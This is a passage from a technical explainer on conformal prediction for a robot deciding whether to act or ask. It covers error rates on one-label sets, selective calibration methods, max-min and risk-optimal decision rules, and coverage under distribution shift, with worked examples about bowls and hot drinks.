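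A compromise is to choose some groups in advance and calibrate each separately. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give the example of grouping people by sex or age when predicting Alzheimer's disease, which about twice as many women as men have. A robot manufacturer could use one calibration set for homes and another for restaurants, and 90% set coverage would then hold in each. This works for a few groups chosen beforehand, but it doesn't automatically guarantee coverage for the group that matters most here, the inputs for which the robot gets a one-label set and acts.

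### How often a one-label set is wrong

A prediction set misses when it doesn't contain the correct label. Misses can be empty sets, one-label sets, or larger sets, so if the miss rate is α, one-label misses make up at most α of all cases. If a share s of all cases get one-label sets, the error rate on those sets is therefore at most α/s.

If 10% of prediction sets miss the correct label and 25% contain only one label, up to 40% of the one-label sets can be wrong. Out of 100 instructions, the robot acts on the 25 with one-label sets and may get ten of them wrong, and the 90% guarantee still holds. If 10% or fewer of the sets contain one label, all of those could be wrong, so the guarantee puts no limit on the error rate when the robot acts.

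With more than two options, the error rate can be well below the limit, because sets of two or more options can also miss the correct one. If six of the ten misses are sets of two or three options, the robot gets four of its 25 actions wrong, or 16%. With two options, a set that contains both can't miss, so if no sets are empty, every miss is a wrong one-option set. The error rate then equals the miss rate divided by the share of one-option sets. The two-label examples from Mehrtens and colleagues follow this rule.

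This can happen even if the classifier's confidence scores are exactly the true probabilities. Suppose there are two bowls. For 80% of instructions, each bowl has a 50% probability of being the correct one, and for the other 20%, one bowl has 60% and the other 40%. The correct label has a misfit score of 0.6 in only 8% of cases and at most 0.5 in the rest, so with a large calibration set and α = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.5. The robot asks about the 50–50 instructions and acts on the 60–40 ones, getting 40% of those wrong. Chow's rule would decline to act on any of these instructions if asking a question is less than 0.4 times as bad as making a mistake.

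The conformal method acts here because it is allowed to miss in 10% of all cases, and none of those misses come from the ambiguous ones. Lowering α to 5% moves the cutoff to 0.6, so every set contains both bowls and the robot never acts.

Jin and Ren report a large gap of this kind in real drug discovery data. In an earlier analysis by Jin and Emmanuel Candès, the permitted miss rate was 1%, but more than 30% of the prediction sets containing only the label "active" were wrong. By the division above, such sets can make up at most about 3% of compounds. A chemist who ordered tests on exactly those compounds would find that more than 30% of them were not active.

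Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues turn the division into a formula for two labels that accounts for empty sets, which never contain the correct label. The error rate on one-label sets is α minus the share of empty sets, divided by the share of one-label sets. A developer can estimate this rate without knowing any correct answers. Suppose a system processes 1,000 two-bowl instructions at α = 0.1 and gets 20 empty sets and 250 one-label sets. About 100 sets should miss the correct label, including the 20 empty ones, so about 80 of the 250 one-label sets, or 32%, are wrong.

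This estimate makes the developer aware of errors but does not prevent them. It is also noisy when there are few one-label sets. With more than two labels, it estimates only the upper limit, because some of the misses may come from larger sets. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest splitting such tasks into yes-or-no questions, such as "is it the plastic bowl or not?" The formula then applies to each question, but extending it to a robot that combines five answers into one choice requires a further argument.

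Their experiments also show that a developer can't always choose the rejection rate. On one dataset with a simple classifier, at most about 40% of the sets held one label at any α, so the classifier had to reject at least about 60% of inputs. Some rejection rates occurred at two values of α with different error rates, in which case the smaller α is better.

Their formula for a single fixed calibration set contains a mistake. To guard against an unlucky calibration set, the developer calibrates at the reduced level described above, such as 6.1% instead of 10%. The overall miss rate is then at most 10% with 95% confidence. The printed formula for one-label sets uses 6.1% in its numerator, but the step before it justifies only 10%. With no empty sets and 25% one-label sets, the printed formula limits the miss rate among one-label sets to 24%, while the correct limit is 40%. The 24% limit can't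 hold with 95% confidence, because the true overall miss rate is above 6.1% for roughly half of all calibration sets.

### Asking for more one-label sets

Raising the share of one-label sets, s, would lower the limit α/s. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* proposes a misfit score, SOCOP, designed to raise that share. The score is derived by minimising the probability of a set with more than one label, plus a weight λ times the average set size, while keeping set coverage at 1 − α. When λ is very large, only size matters, and the result is the ordinary method based on one minus the confidence.

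When λ is zero, only the number of one-label sets matters, so the set contains either the top label alone or every possible label. Once a set has a second label, adding the rest carries no further penalty and removes any chance of a miss.

This pure version is a selective classifier. It gives the top label if its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise returns the full list of labels, which gives the user no information. It differs from Geifman and El-Yaniv's method in how the developer sets the threshold. Here, wrong answers must make up at most a share α of all inputs, while Geifman and El-Yaniv limit them as a share of the inputs that the classifier answers.

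All misses by the pure version are wrong one-label sets, because sets that contain every label can't miss and the pure version returns no empty sets. The table below divides 5% by the published share of one-label sets at 95% set coverage for each of three tasks. The tasks are classifying ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories with the network ResNet152-v2, classifying microscope images of kidney cells into eight types, and answering four-option exam questions with the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

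| Task | Ordinary method | SOCOP | Pure version (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 53% one-label, error up to 9.4% | 63% one-label, error up to 7.9% | 75% one-label, error 6.7% |
| Kidney cells | 21% one-label, error up to 24% | 36% one-label, error up to 14% | 44% one-label, error 11% |
| Exam questions | 33% one-label, error up to 15% | 41% one-label, error up to 12% | 46% one-label, error 11% |

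The limit falls from left to right, but the error rate may not. If exactly 5% of sets miss, the figure in the last column is the error rate itself. The figures in the other columns are worst cases, and the true rate could be much lower because some of the misses can occur among larger sets.

There is some evidence that misses are more common among larger sets. For the photographs, the experimenters grouped the sets by size and measured how far coverage strayed from 95% in the worst group. For the ordinary method, the gap was about 20 points. That group can't be the one-label sets, because their error rate was at most 9.4%, which puts their coverage less than 5 points below 95%. So some group of larger sets missed the correct label about a quarter of the time. A robot would ask a question instead of acting on those sets, so these misses would only have made the question badly worded.

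Suppose one method gives a robot 40 one-label sets out of 100, two of which are wrong, and eight of its 60 larger sets miss the correct label. A second method gives 60 one-label sets, ten of which are wrong, and its other 40 sets contain every label. Both have 90% set coverage. The second lets the robot skip 60 questions instead of 40, but its error rate when it acts is 17% instead of 5%. SOCOP's optimisation would prefer the second method if λ were small enough, because it constrains only the total number of misses, not which sets they fall in.

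### Calibrating only on the cases that the system selects

Jin and Ren keep the ranking argument but change which calibration cases it uses. When the robot selects an instruction because its prediction set holds one label, that instruction is no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases as a whole. Their method therefore compares it only with calibration cases that the same rule would have selected.

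To find them, the method swaps the new instruction with each calibration case in turn. It gives the new instruction a tentative label, since a calibration case needs one, and reruns the selection rule. If the rule selects the calibration case now in the new instruction's place, that case joins what Jin and Ren call the reference set. The new instruction is exchangeable with the cases in this set, even given that the rule selected it, so the earlier proof applies with fewer scores to rank. The developer takes the cutoff from the reference set alone and builds a second prediction set.

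The second set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α, given that the rule selected the instruction. This guarantee, called selection-conditional coverage, holds for any selection rule that doesn't depend on the order of the calibration cases. For example, the rule could pick the ten highest-scoring drugs, or as many patients as a budget allows.

Suppose that 25 of the 99 calibration cases have one-label sets and the robot has two bowls to choose from. If we ignore a small adjustment for how each swap can shift the first cutoff, those 25 cases are the reference set. With α = 0.1, the rank is ⌈26 × 0.9⌉ = 24. If only one of the 25 one-label sets was wrong, that case has the highest misfit score. The 24th smallest score then belongs to a case that the classifier got right, so the second set usually still contains one bowl.

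If ten of the 25 were wrong, the 24th smallest score belongs to one of the mistakes. The second set then contains both bowls, unless the classifier is more confident than it was in nine of its ten mistakes. The robot would usually ask, which is sensible when 40% of its one-label sets are wrong.

However, this guarantee covers all the instructions that the rule selected first, and the robot doesn't act on all of them. If it acts only when the second set also holds one label, it makes another selection. Suppose the rule first selects 100 instructions, and 10 of their second sets miss the correct bowl. If 50 of the second sets hold one bowl, up to 10 of those 50 could be wrong, or 20%. The same division therefore applies again, though to a smaller gap.

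The reference set can also be too small, since 90% coverage requires at least nine cases. If one-label sets are as rare as the "active" sets in the drug data, a calibration set of a few hundred cases may supply only a few reference cases.

### Controlling the share of wrong sets

Another group of methods chooses which cases to report and builds their sets in one procedure, so that the user can act on every reported set. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the user define which sets count as informative. For the robot, those would be sets with at most one label. The method then limits the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported sets that miss the true label. That share counts as zero if the method reports nothing.

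The basic procedure, InfoSP, works on a batch of cases. Suppose the batch has 100 instructions and the target is 10%. For each instruction, InfoSP finds the smallest permitted miss rate at which the set shrinks to one label. It then finds the largest number k such that at least k instructions get a one-label set at a miss rate of k/100 × 10%. If k is 40, the robot acts on those 40 instructions, using sets calibrated for a 4% miss rate.

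The level is 4% because about four of the 100 sets would then miss. Even if all four are among the 40 that the robot acts on, the error rate is 10%. (The full proof is harder, because k depends on the same data as the sets.) Any empty sets among the 40 count as misses, so leaving them out can only lower the error rate.

InfoSP becomes very cautious when few instructions qualify. If the robot could act on only 20 instructions out of 1,000, each set would need a miss rate of 0.2%, and the calibration set would need at least 499 cases before the method could leave out any label. Gazin and colleagues also propose InfoSCOP, which first uses part of the calibration data to remove unpromising cases. Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, note that it is unclear how to tune this step.

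A bigger problem is that a low false coverage rate does not ensure that a robot receiving one instruction at a time is usually right when it acts. Jin and Ren point out that, with a single new case, any conformal prediction set with 90% coverage already has a false coverage rate of at most 10%, however the user selects cases. This rate is then just the probability that the robot acts and is wrong. If it acts on 25% of instructions and gets 40% of those wrong, the probability is 10%, which meets the target.

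Solomon and colleagues make the connection exact for independent cases. They define the marginal false coverage rate as the expected number of wrong reported sets divided by the expected number of reported sets. For one-label sets, this is the selective risk. The ordinary false coverage rate equals the marginal rate times the probability that the method reports at least one set. For one instruction, that gives 40% × 25% = 10%. In a batch of 100 instructions, the robot almost certainly acts at least once, so the two rates are nearly equal.

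The OGInfoSP procedure is designed to report as many useful sets as possible while limiting the marginal rate. It scores each candidate set by taking the classifier's estimated probability that the set is correct, weighting it by how useful the set is, and adding a penalty weight μ times the amount by which the unweighted probability exceeds 1 − α. The added term is negative for sets whose probability is below 1 − α. The procedure picks the candidate with the highest score and reports it if the score is positive. It raises μ from zero until the share of wrong sets, estimated from the calibration cases, is at or below the target.

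When only one-label sets count as informative, this is again a confidence threshold. The robot acts if the top label's probability is greater than (1 − α)μ/(1 + μ). With α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.45 when μ is 1 and 0.81 when μ is 9, and it can never go above 0.90. This cap is a weakness if the classifier is overconfident. Suppose the classifier is wrong 15% of the time when its confidence is above 0.90, but only 2% of the time when its confidence is above 0.99. A threshold of 0.99 would meet the 10% target, but the procedure can't set one that high. The procedure would report nothing, so the robot would always ask.

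OGInfoSP-Cal, a variant for cases that arrive one at a time, chooses μ from the calibration set alone. It adds one to both the number of wrong sets and the number of reported sets, and requires the ratio of the first to the second to be at most α. Suppose that at some threshold the robot would act on 300 of 1,000 calibration scenarios, with wrong sets in 24 of them. The ratio is 25/301, or 8.3%, so this threshold meets a 10% target.

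Solomon and colleagues prove a bound on the ordinary false coverage rate for each future case taken separately. The bound holds at any sample size, but this rate has the weakness that Jin and Ren describe. Their proof for the marginal rate, which is the one a robot's owner would care about, requires further conditions and holds only in the limit of large training and calibration sets.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's calculation, applied to the same 24 errors in 300, gives an upper limit on selective risk of about 11% with 95% confidence, even before the correction for trying several thresholds. Meeting a 10% target would therefore require a stricter threshold, which would make the robot ask more often. In return, the limit holds at any sample size and applies to the one threshold that the manufacturer installs in every robot.

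## Theorems about choosing one action for a whole prediction set

The guarantees so far limit how often a prediction set or a chosen label is wrong, but they don't account for how bad each mistake is. Under the one-label rule, the system asks whenever a set has two labels, even though a single action is sometimes good enough for every label in the set. Acting on a one-label set is also sometimes too risky.

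### Tea, coffee and hot water

Suppose a person asks a robot for a hot drink and then leaves the room. The possible labels are tea and coffee, and the robot can do four things, with these payoffs:

| Action | Person wants tea | Person wants coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Brew tea | 10 | −5 |
| Brew coffee | −5 | 10 |
| Boil water | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

If the prediction set is {tea, coffee}, the worst payoff is −5 for brewing either drink, 4 for boiling water and 0 for waiting. The max-min rule picks the action with the best worst case over the set, so the robot boils water. It has done something useful without a one-label set. (The same can happen when several learned goals recommend one action.)

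A one-label set doesn't guarantee a good action either. If the set is {tea}, the robot brews tea, and if the person wanted coffee, the payoff is −5. Boiling water would have had a payoff of 4. When tea has probability p, brewing it has an average payoff of 15p − 5, which is higher than the payoff of boiling water only if p is above 60%. In the previous section's example with two bowls, 40% of the one-label sets were wrong even though 90% of all sets contained the correct label. At that error rate, brewing would have an average payoff of 4, the same as boiling water.

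Asking can be added to the table as another action. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) treats refusing to act, or passing the decision to a person, as an ordinary action with a payoff. Suppose the person is still in the room, and asking takes 1 point off the payoff because it is a small nuisance. Asking and then brewing the right drink scores 9 whichever drink the person wants, so boiling water is no longer worth considering. Brewing tea without asking is better only if p is above 14/15, or about 93%. This is Chow's rule again, with a question one-fifteenth as bad as a wrong drink. In what follows, the person has left and the robot can't ask.

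### A floor under the payoff

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that the max-min rule is optimal for one kind of agent if the prediction sets are well chosen, even though the rule ignores how likely each label is.

This agent wants a payoff that it can rely on with probability 1 − α. For each request, it picks an action and a floor, a payoff that it claims the action will reach. The claim must be true for at least a share 1 − α of all requests, and the best policy that meets this condition has the highest average floor. In finance, the corresponding quantity for a single decision is called value at risk. The agent ignores how low the payoff falls on the remaining requests.

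According to the theorem, two problems have the same best average floor. In the first, the agent chooses actions and floors directly. In the second, it chooses prediction sets that contain the correct label with probability at least 1 − α, applies the max-min rule to each set, and uses the worst payoff over the set as the floor.

One direction of the proof starts from the sets. Whenever a set contains the correct label, the payoff is at least the worst payoff over the set, which is the floor. This happens at least 1 − α of the time, so the floors satisfy the requirement. (Kiyani and colleagues write that the floor holds exactly as often as the set contains the label. It can hold more often, since an action may also pay well for a label outside the set, but the proof only needs "at least".)

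The other direction starts from any policy and builds the sets from it. For each request, the set contains every label for which the policy's action has a payoff of at least the claimed floor. If the policy brews tea with a floor of 10, the set is {tea}. If it boils water with a floor of 4, the set is {tea, coffee}. The correct label is in the set exactly when the action's payoff for that label reaches the floor, so the sets have the required coverage. The max-min rule then gives a floor at least as high as the original policy's, because the original action already reaches that floor on every label in the set. The new floor can be higher. For example, if the policy brews tea with a floor of only −5, the set is {tea, coffee}, and the max-min rule boils water instead, which raises the floor to 4.

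If a policy boils water and claims a payoff of 10, which boiling water doesn't give under any label, the set is empty. The proof replaces an empty set with a set containing one label for which the highest payoff in the table is possible, such as {tea}. This can't reduce coverage, and no floor is higher than the highest payoff.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows the payoffs and the true probability of each label for each request. The payoffs must also be non-negative, but adding 5 to every entry in the table ensures this without changing which action is best. The most important limitation is that the proof first picks the action and then constructs a set from which the max-min rule can recover it. This shows that a set can contain all the information this agent needs, but not that a conformal set built without knowing the payoffs will.

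Kiyani and colleagues also consider an agent that knows only the sets and their coverage. For α below 0.5, they prove that the max-min rule gives the highest average floor in the worst case over all distributions that fit the coverage guarantee. The worst distribution puts every request on the input whose set allows the lowest floor. If some possible request has the set {tea, coffee}, the worst-case value is 4. A robot that boils water for every request, even when the set is {tea}, also gets 4. So the max-min rule is one of the best rules by this standard, but much more timid rules can do equally well.

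### Sets built for the payoffs

Kiyani and colleagues show how an agent can find the best prediction set with coverage of at least t for one particular request. For each action, the agent finds the highest payoff that the action reaches or exceeds with probability at least t. It takes the action for which this payoff is highest, and the set contains every label for which that action's payoff is at least that high.

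The resulting sets can differ from those a size-minimising method would return. Suppose the robot can also pour juice, and the probabilities are 82% for tea, 10% for juice and 8% for coffee. Pouring juice has a utility of 10 if it is right and −5 if not. If the person wants juice, brewing either hot drink has a utility of −5 and boiling water has a utility of −1. A method that adds labels from the most probable down until it reaches 90% returns {tea, juice}. No action is good for both, so the max-min rule picks waiting, which has a worst-case utility of 0. The set {tea, coffee} is the same size and has a probability of exactly 90%, and it lets the robot boil water, with a worst-case utility of 4. No confidence threshold can produce this set, because any threshold low enough to include coffee also includes juice.

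Lowering the required coverage can even replace one label in the best set with another. Suppose tea has a probability of 55% and coffee 45%, and correctly choosing coffee is now worth 12 instead of 10. If the set needs 50% coverage, the best choice is {tea}, with a floor of 10. If it needs only 45%, the best choice is {coffee}, with a floor of 12. Ordinary conformal sets can only lose labels as the required coverage falls.

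The agent also has to decide how to divide the permitted misses among requests. Kiyani and colleagues show that a single number, β, is enough to do this. Each request gets the level of coverage that maximises its floor plus β times the coverage, and the agent adjusts β until coverage averages 1 − α.

With the original two drinks, brewing the likelier one has a floor of 10 and coverage p, the probability of that drink, while boiling water has a floor of 4 and coverage 1. The robot therefore brews if 10 + βp > 4 + β, or equivalently if 1 − p < 6/β. When β is 60, it brews if p is above 90%. This is the same rule as the pure version of SOCOP in the previous section, so it too limits wrong drinks only as a share of all requests.

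The true probabilities are unknown in practice, so Kiyani and colleagues' method, Risk-Averse Calibration, uses a classifier's estimates and sets β with a calibration set. As with ordinary conformal sets, the guarantee holds even when the estimates are bad, and bad estimates only lower the floors.

### Should the decision use a set at all?

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, object that a prediction set doesn't show which of its members are more likely. An agent that wants the highest average payoff needs those probabilities. In the example with juice, brewing tea has an average payoff of 7.3 and boiling water has one of 3.5. But the set {tea, coffee} is the same whether tea has a probability of 82% or 45%, so an agent following the max-min rule boils water in both cases.

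An agent that has only the set must get probabilities from somewhere else, and Hullman and colleagues list several ways a person might do this. Take the set {tea, coffee} with the original payoffs. Someone who splits the probability evenly between the labels should boil water, since brewing tea has an average payoff of only 2.5. Someone who remembers that this person picks tea on 80% of mornings should brew tea, which has an average payoff of 7. Someone whose records show that tea was right 55% of the time when this set came up should also boil water. Hullman and colleagues conclude that no single procedure is best for an agent that cares about the average payoff.

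The objection seems even stronger for robots than for people. A doctor may see only the set, but a robot's software computes the set from confidence scores, so it has no need to discard them. The defence of sets is that the scores may be wrong. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that the data needed to make probabilities match observed frequencies grows exponentially with the number of labels. A conformal method can guarantee set coverage with far fewer cases. This justifies the coverage guarantee, but not ignoring the scores once the set has been built.

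Their second objection is that some applied papers describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty, although the guarantee is only marginal, meaning it holds on average across cases and not necessarily for each decision.

Floors have the same problem. Suppose the robot is certain about 80% of requests, and for the other 20% tea and coffee are equally likely. With α at 10%, the best policy by Kiyani and colleagues' standard is to brew a drink every time and always claim a floor of 10. The robot gets half of the ambiguous requests wrong, which is 10% of all requests, so the guarantee holds. No policy can have a higher average floor, because no payoff is above 10. But the robot guesses on the ambiguous requests, for an average payoff of 2.5, when it could have boiled water for a payoff of 4. The people who made those requests each had a 50% chance of getting the wrong drink,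 yet the robot claimed the same floor of 10 for them as for everyone else.

Kiyani and colleagues say that guarantees that hold on average over all cases may not be enough in many practical settings. Their theory extends to guarantees for groups chosen in advance. If the ambiguous requests were one such group, the robot could brew for at most a fifth of them. Kiyani and colleagues leave guarantees for each action, such as "when the robot brews tea", to future work.

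Their experiments show why someone might accept these problems. The first used chest X-rays with four labels (normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity) and four actions (no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing). One policy used the calibration set to adjust the classifier's probabilities, then chose the action with the highest average payoff. It did best on average, but it chose no action for more than 60% of the COVID-19 patients. Risk-Averse Calibration with α at 2% chose no action for fewer than 10% of them, and its average payoff was less than 5% lower. In the second experiment, on film recommendations with α at 5%, Risk-Averse Calibration recommended 75% fewer of the films that users had rated 1 or 2, but its average payoff fell by 15%.

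The X-ray result may reflect the payoffs more than the difference between sets and probabilities. For a healthy patient, the payoff was 10 for doing nothing and 4 for testing. For a COVID-19 patient, the payoffs were 0 and 8. If those are the only two possibilities, doing nothing has the higher average payoff whenever the patient is more than 57% likely to be healthy. Sending home a patient with a 40% chance of COVID-19 therefore gives the higher average payoff. If that is unacceptable, the payoff of 0 for missing a case is too high, and the obvious fix is to lower it.

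### Rare, very large losses

Lowering that payoff would fix the policy that uses probabilities, but it might not change the max-min rule. In the calculation for the two drinks, the robot compared floors of 10 and 4 and didn't use the −5. If the wrong drink had a payoff of −5,000, the robot would still build the same sets and brew the same drinks, and the floor of 10 would still hold 95% of the time.

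Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, replace the floor with the average loss. They find the highest average loss an action can have if the set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. The worst distribution puts probability 1 − α on the label with the highest loss inside the set and α on the label with the highest loss outside it, provided the outside one is worse. The highest possible average loss is therefore the worst loss inside the set, plus α times any amount by which the worst loss outside exceeds it. Their rule picks the action that minimizes this total. It also resolves the ambiguity that Hullman and colleagues describe, but by assuming the worst about every probability that the set does not specify.

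To apply the rule to the drinks, let the loss be the shortfall from the best payoff of 10. Boiling water then loses 6, the right drink loses 0 and the wrong drink loses 15. With the set {tea} and α at 5%, brewing tea has a worst average loss of 0.05 × 15 = 0.75, which is less than 6, so the robot brews tea. If the wrong drink loses 120 instead, the two actions tie at 6. For any larger loss, the robot boils water even though the set contains only one label.

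Now suppose the wrong drink can cause a severe allergic reaction, with a loss of 10,000. A 95% guarantee allows an average loss of up to 500 from brewing, compared with 6 from boiling water. Brewing is worthwhile only if α is below 0.06%, and at that level a conformal method needs at least 1,666 calibration cases to exclude any label from a set.

Wang and Dobriban also work out which sets are best for their rule when the true probabilities are known. For the two drinks, with β again as the weight on coverage, the robot brews if 1 − p is less than 6/(L + β), where L is the loss from the wrong drink. Kiyani and colleagues' condition was 6/β, without the L. With the L included, the robot never brews at a probability below 60% when L is 15, or below 99.94% when L is 10,000. It would have boiled water for all the 50–50 requests above. With more than two labels, the method is more cautious than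 necessary because it treats every miss as though it caused the largest loss.

They tested this by repeating the X-ray experiment with the original payoffs turned into losses, and then with the losses for severe mismatches multiplied by ten. In the second version, when the prediction set is {normal}, the loss is 100 for doing nothing if the patient is ill and 6 for testing a healthy patient. Their rule therefore selects a test whenever α is above 6%, but the max-min rule never does for this set. With the original losses, doing nothing loses at most 10, so the two rules agree at any reasonable α.

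The results fit this pattern. With the original losses, the two rules performed almost identically on sets built without regard to the payoffs. With the larger losses, Risk-Averse Calibration's average loss rose sharply as α increased, while that of Wang and Dobriban's full method, Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction, stayed stable. The full method nearly matched the policy based on probabilities and almost eliminated the worst mistakes. Wang and Dobriban found similar results in a toy driving task made from road photographs, where Risk-Averse Calibration's loss began to rise once α passed about 3%.

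However, the formula assumes that coverage is at least 1 − α for each request separately, which no method can guarantee without further assumptions. Wang and Dobriban say so, and their method guarantees only average coverage. If α is 10% but the {tea} sets are wrong 40% of the time, as in the example with bowls, the average loss from brewing on those requests is 4,000, but the formula gives 1,000. Across all requests, the average loss is still at most the average of the worst losses inside the sets, plus α times the largest possible loss. With α at 10%, the second term alone is 1,000 per request, more than 160 times the loss from always boiling water.

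## Theorems about changes in the distribution

The prediction sets' 90% coverage is an average over requests like those in the calibration set. If the robot moves to other homes, or its owners change their habits, the proof no longer applies to the requests it gets. How much goes wrong and which repair to choose both depend on what changed.

### What can change

Suppose a manufacturer calibrates a robot in family homes and then sells it to restaurants. It gets instructions such as "plate table six", which no family gave it. The inputs are new, but people would have interpreted the same instruction in the same scene the same way before. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that the probabilities of the inputs change while the probability of each label for a given input stays the same.

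The mix of cases can also change without any new kinds of case appearing. A home with small children might produce many more vague requests than the calibration homes did. This is still covariate shift, as long as each request means what it meant before.

Label shift is a change in how often people want each thing, while the way they ask for it stays the same. Suppose 80% of the people who ask for a hot drink want tea, and then some coffee drinkers move in and the share falls to 40%. If tea drinkers and coffee drinkers phrase their requests as they always did, "a hot drink, please" becomes less likely to mean tea.

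The same words in the same scene can also come to mean something else, which researchers often call concept shift. In every calibration home, "clear the table" meant "load the dishwasher", but in one new home the dishwasher is broken and the phrase means "stack the plates by the sink". If the robot can't see that the dishwasher is broken, the input is identical and only the label is different.

The robot can cause a shift itself. It puts the dishes away, so its own actions partly determine what it sees on the counter next week. People who are tired of being asked "which bowl?" may start naming the bowl, or stop asking the robot to fetch bowls. The developer may also keep training the classifier on new cases, which changes the scores even if the household stays the same.

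### How much coverage a shift can cost

Suppose 90% of the calibration requests are clear and 10% are vague. The prediction set misses the correct label for 5% of the clear requests and 55% of the vague ones, so it misses 4.5% + 5.5% = 10% of requests overall, as the developer intended. If half of the requests in a new home are vague, it misses 2.5% + 27.5% = 30%, even though the cutoff and the miss rate for each kind of request are the same.

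A shift can also raise set coverage without lowering the robot's error rate when it acts. Suppose the robot acts only on one-label sets. Out of 100 requests, 80 are clear and get one-label sets, 4 of them wrong. The other 20 are vague, and 6 of their sets also miss the right label. Coverage is 90%, and the robot errs 5% of the time when it acts. In a home with only the clear requests, coverage would be 95%. In another home, 20 requests that look clear but aren't replace the vague ones. Each gets a one-label set, and 5 of these are wrong. Coverage rises to 91%, but the robot's error rate when it acts rises to 9%.

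The total variation distance between two sources of cases is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two sources. For the two mixes of clear and vague requests, the event whose probability differs most is "the request is vague", with probabilities of 10% and 50%, so the distance is 40 points. A miss is also an event, so moving from one source to the other can't change the miss rate by more than 40 points. In the example it changed by 20.

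This short argument assumes that all the calibration cases come from one source. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound on lost coverage that assumes nothing about how the cases are related. The usual proof requires that swapping the new case with a calibration case changes no probabilities. Barber and colleagues measure the change from each swap by the total variation distance between the original sequence of cases and the swapped one. With n calibration cases, the lost coverage is at most the sum of these n distances divided by n + 1. If the cases are exchangeable, all the distances are zero and no coverage is lost. If the cases are independent and the sources of two of them are a distance d apart, swapping those two changes the sequence by at most 2d − d².

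The bound also covers a method that gives each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1. The developer might give recent cases more weight. Each distance is then multiplied by its case's weight, and the divisor is one plus the sum of the weights.

For example, suppose a household supplied 100 calibration cases in order, and the share of vague cases rose from 10% to 50% after the 80th. Without weights, the bound on lost coverage is 80 × 0.4/101, or about 32 percentage points. If the newest case has a weight of 0.95 and each earlier case weighs 5% less than the next, the bound falls to about 13 points. With a newest weight of 0.90 and a 10% reduction per case, it falls to about 4 points, but the weights then add up to slightly less than 9. For 90% coverage they must total at least 9, just as an unweighted method needs at least nine cases, so this method would have to return every label.

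The developer has to fix these weights before looking at the data, but they do not reduce coverage if there was no shift. Barber and colleagues tested weights like these on records of electricity use in Australia. Coverage for ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while coverage for the weighted version stayed close to the target.

A developer can rarely calculate the distances because they depend on labels as well as inputs, and the labels of new requests are what the robot is trying to predict. Irrelevant differences also increase the distances. If every new kitchen has a green worktop and no calibration kitchen did, the distance is 100 percentage points and the bound is useless, even if the classifier ignores worktops.

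Barber and colleagues therefore prove a tighter version that compares only the misfit scores. Green worktops don't affect it unless they change the scores. But a new case's misfit score depends on its correct label, so the developer needs labelled cases from the new kitchens to estimate the distance between the scores. The developer could use those cases to recalibrate instead.

Even a small distance between the old and new distributions allows a large change in the error rate on the requests the robot acts on. Suppose it acts on 25 of 100 requests and gets 2 wrong, or 8%. A shift of 10 percentage points could replace 10 requests that it used to ask about with 10 that it confidently gets wrong. It then acts on 35 requests and gets 12 wrong, or 34%. The same applies to a selective classifier with a tested threshold.

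### Reweighting by a known ratio

The same four statisticians had already shown how to restore the full guarantee when only the inputs change and the developer knows by how much (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019, *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*). Their method weights each calibration case by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of its input in the new setting divided by the probability of that input in the calibration setting.

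When the share of vague requests goes from 10% to 50%, each vague case gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each clear case gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. With 900 clear and 100 vague calibration cases, each kind has a total weight of 500, which matches the equal shares in the new home. The method sorts the misfit scores as usual but finds the cutoff by adding up weights instead of counting cases. It also includes the new request's weight, treating its unknown score as infinitely high.

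The proof changes one step of the ranking argument. Under exchangeability, if all 1,001 cases are shuffled together, each is equally likely to be the new one. Here a vague case is nine times as likely as a clear one to be the new one, and the weights correct for this.

This makes the robot ask more often, because the sets must be larger. To miss 10% of an equal mix, they might have to miss only 2% of clear requests and 18% of vague ones. The calibration set is also less informative, because a few heavily weighted cases decide the cutoff. Tibshirani and colleagues use a standard formula for the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here gives 360 instead of 1,000. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that coverage therefore varies more from one calibration set to another. Its standard deviation would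 be roughly 1.6 percentage points here, up from 0.9.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of new measurements from the same source. When they resampled the new measurements to favour certain inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%, and the correct weights brought it back to 90.8%. The test was favourable because they had created the shift themselves and so knew the ratio needed to compute the weights.

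In practice the developer would usually have to estimate the ratio. That takes many requests from the new setting but no labels, so nobody has to explain what each request meant. *KMM-CP* (2026) points out that the guarantee is exact only if the ratio is. Barber and colleagues add that these weights, unlike their own fixed ones, give no guarantee if the data turn out to be exchangeable.

The method also requires that every input possible in the new setting was possible in calibration. "Plate table six" could not have occurred in a family home, so its ratio is infinite. Inputs that were very rare in calibration cause a milder version of this problem. If a kind of request made up 0.05% of calibration cases and makes up 10% of new ones, its weight is 200. With 1,000 calibration cases, a new request of this kind has more than 10% of the total weight, so a method with a 90% target returns every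 label. The robot then asks, which is reasonable because it has hardly any evidence.

Angelopoulos and colleagues handle label shift in the same way, with weights that depend on the label. In the hot drinks example, tea cases would get half weight and coffee cases triple weight.

Unlabelled requests can't show that a request's meaning has changed. In the home with the broken dishwasher, the request and the scene look the same as in calibration, so every likelihood ratio is 1, the cutoff stays the same, and the robot still loads the broken dishwasher.

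### Adjusting after each miss

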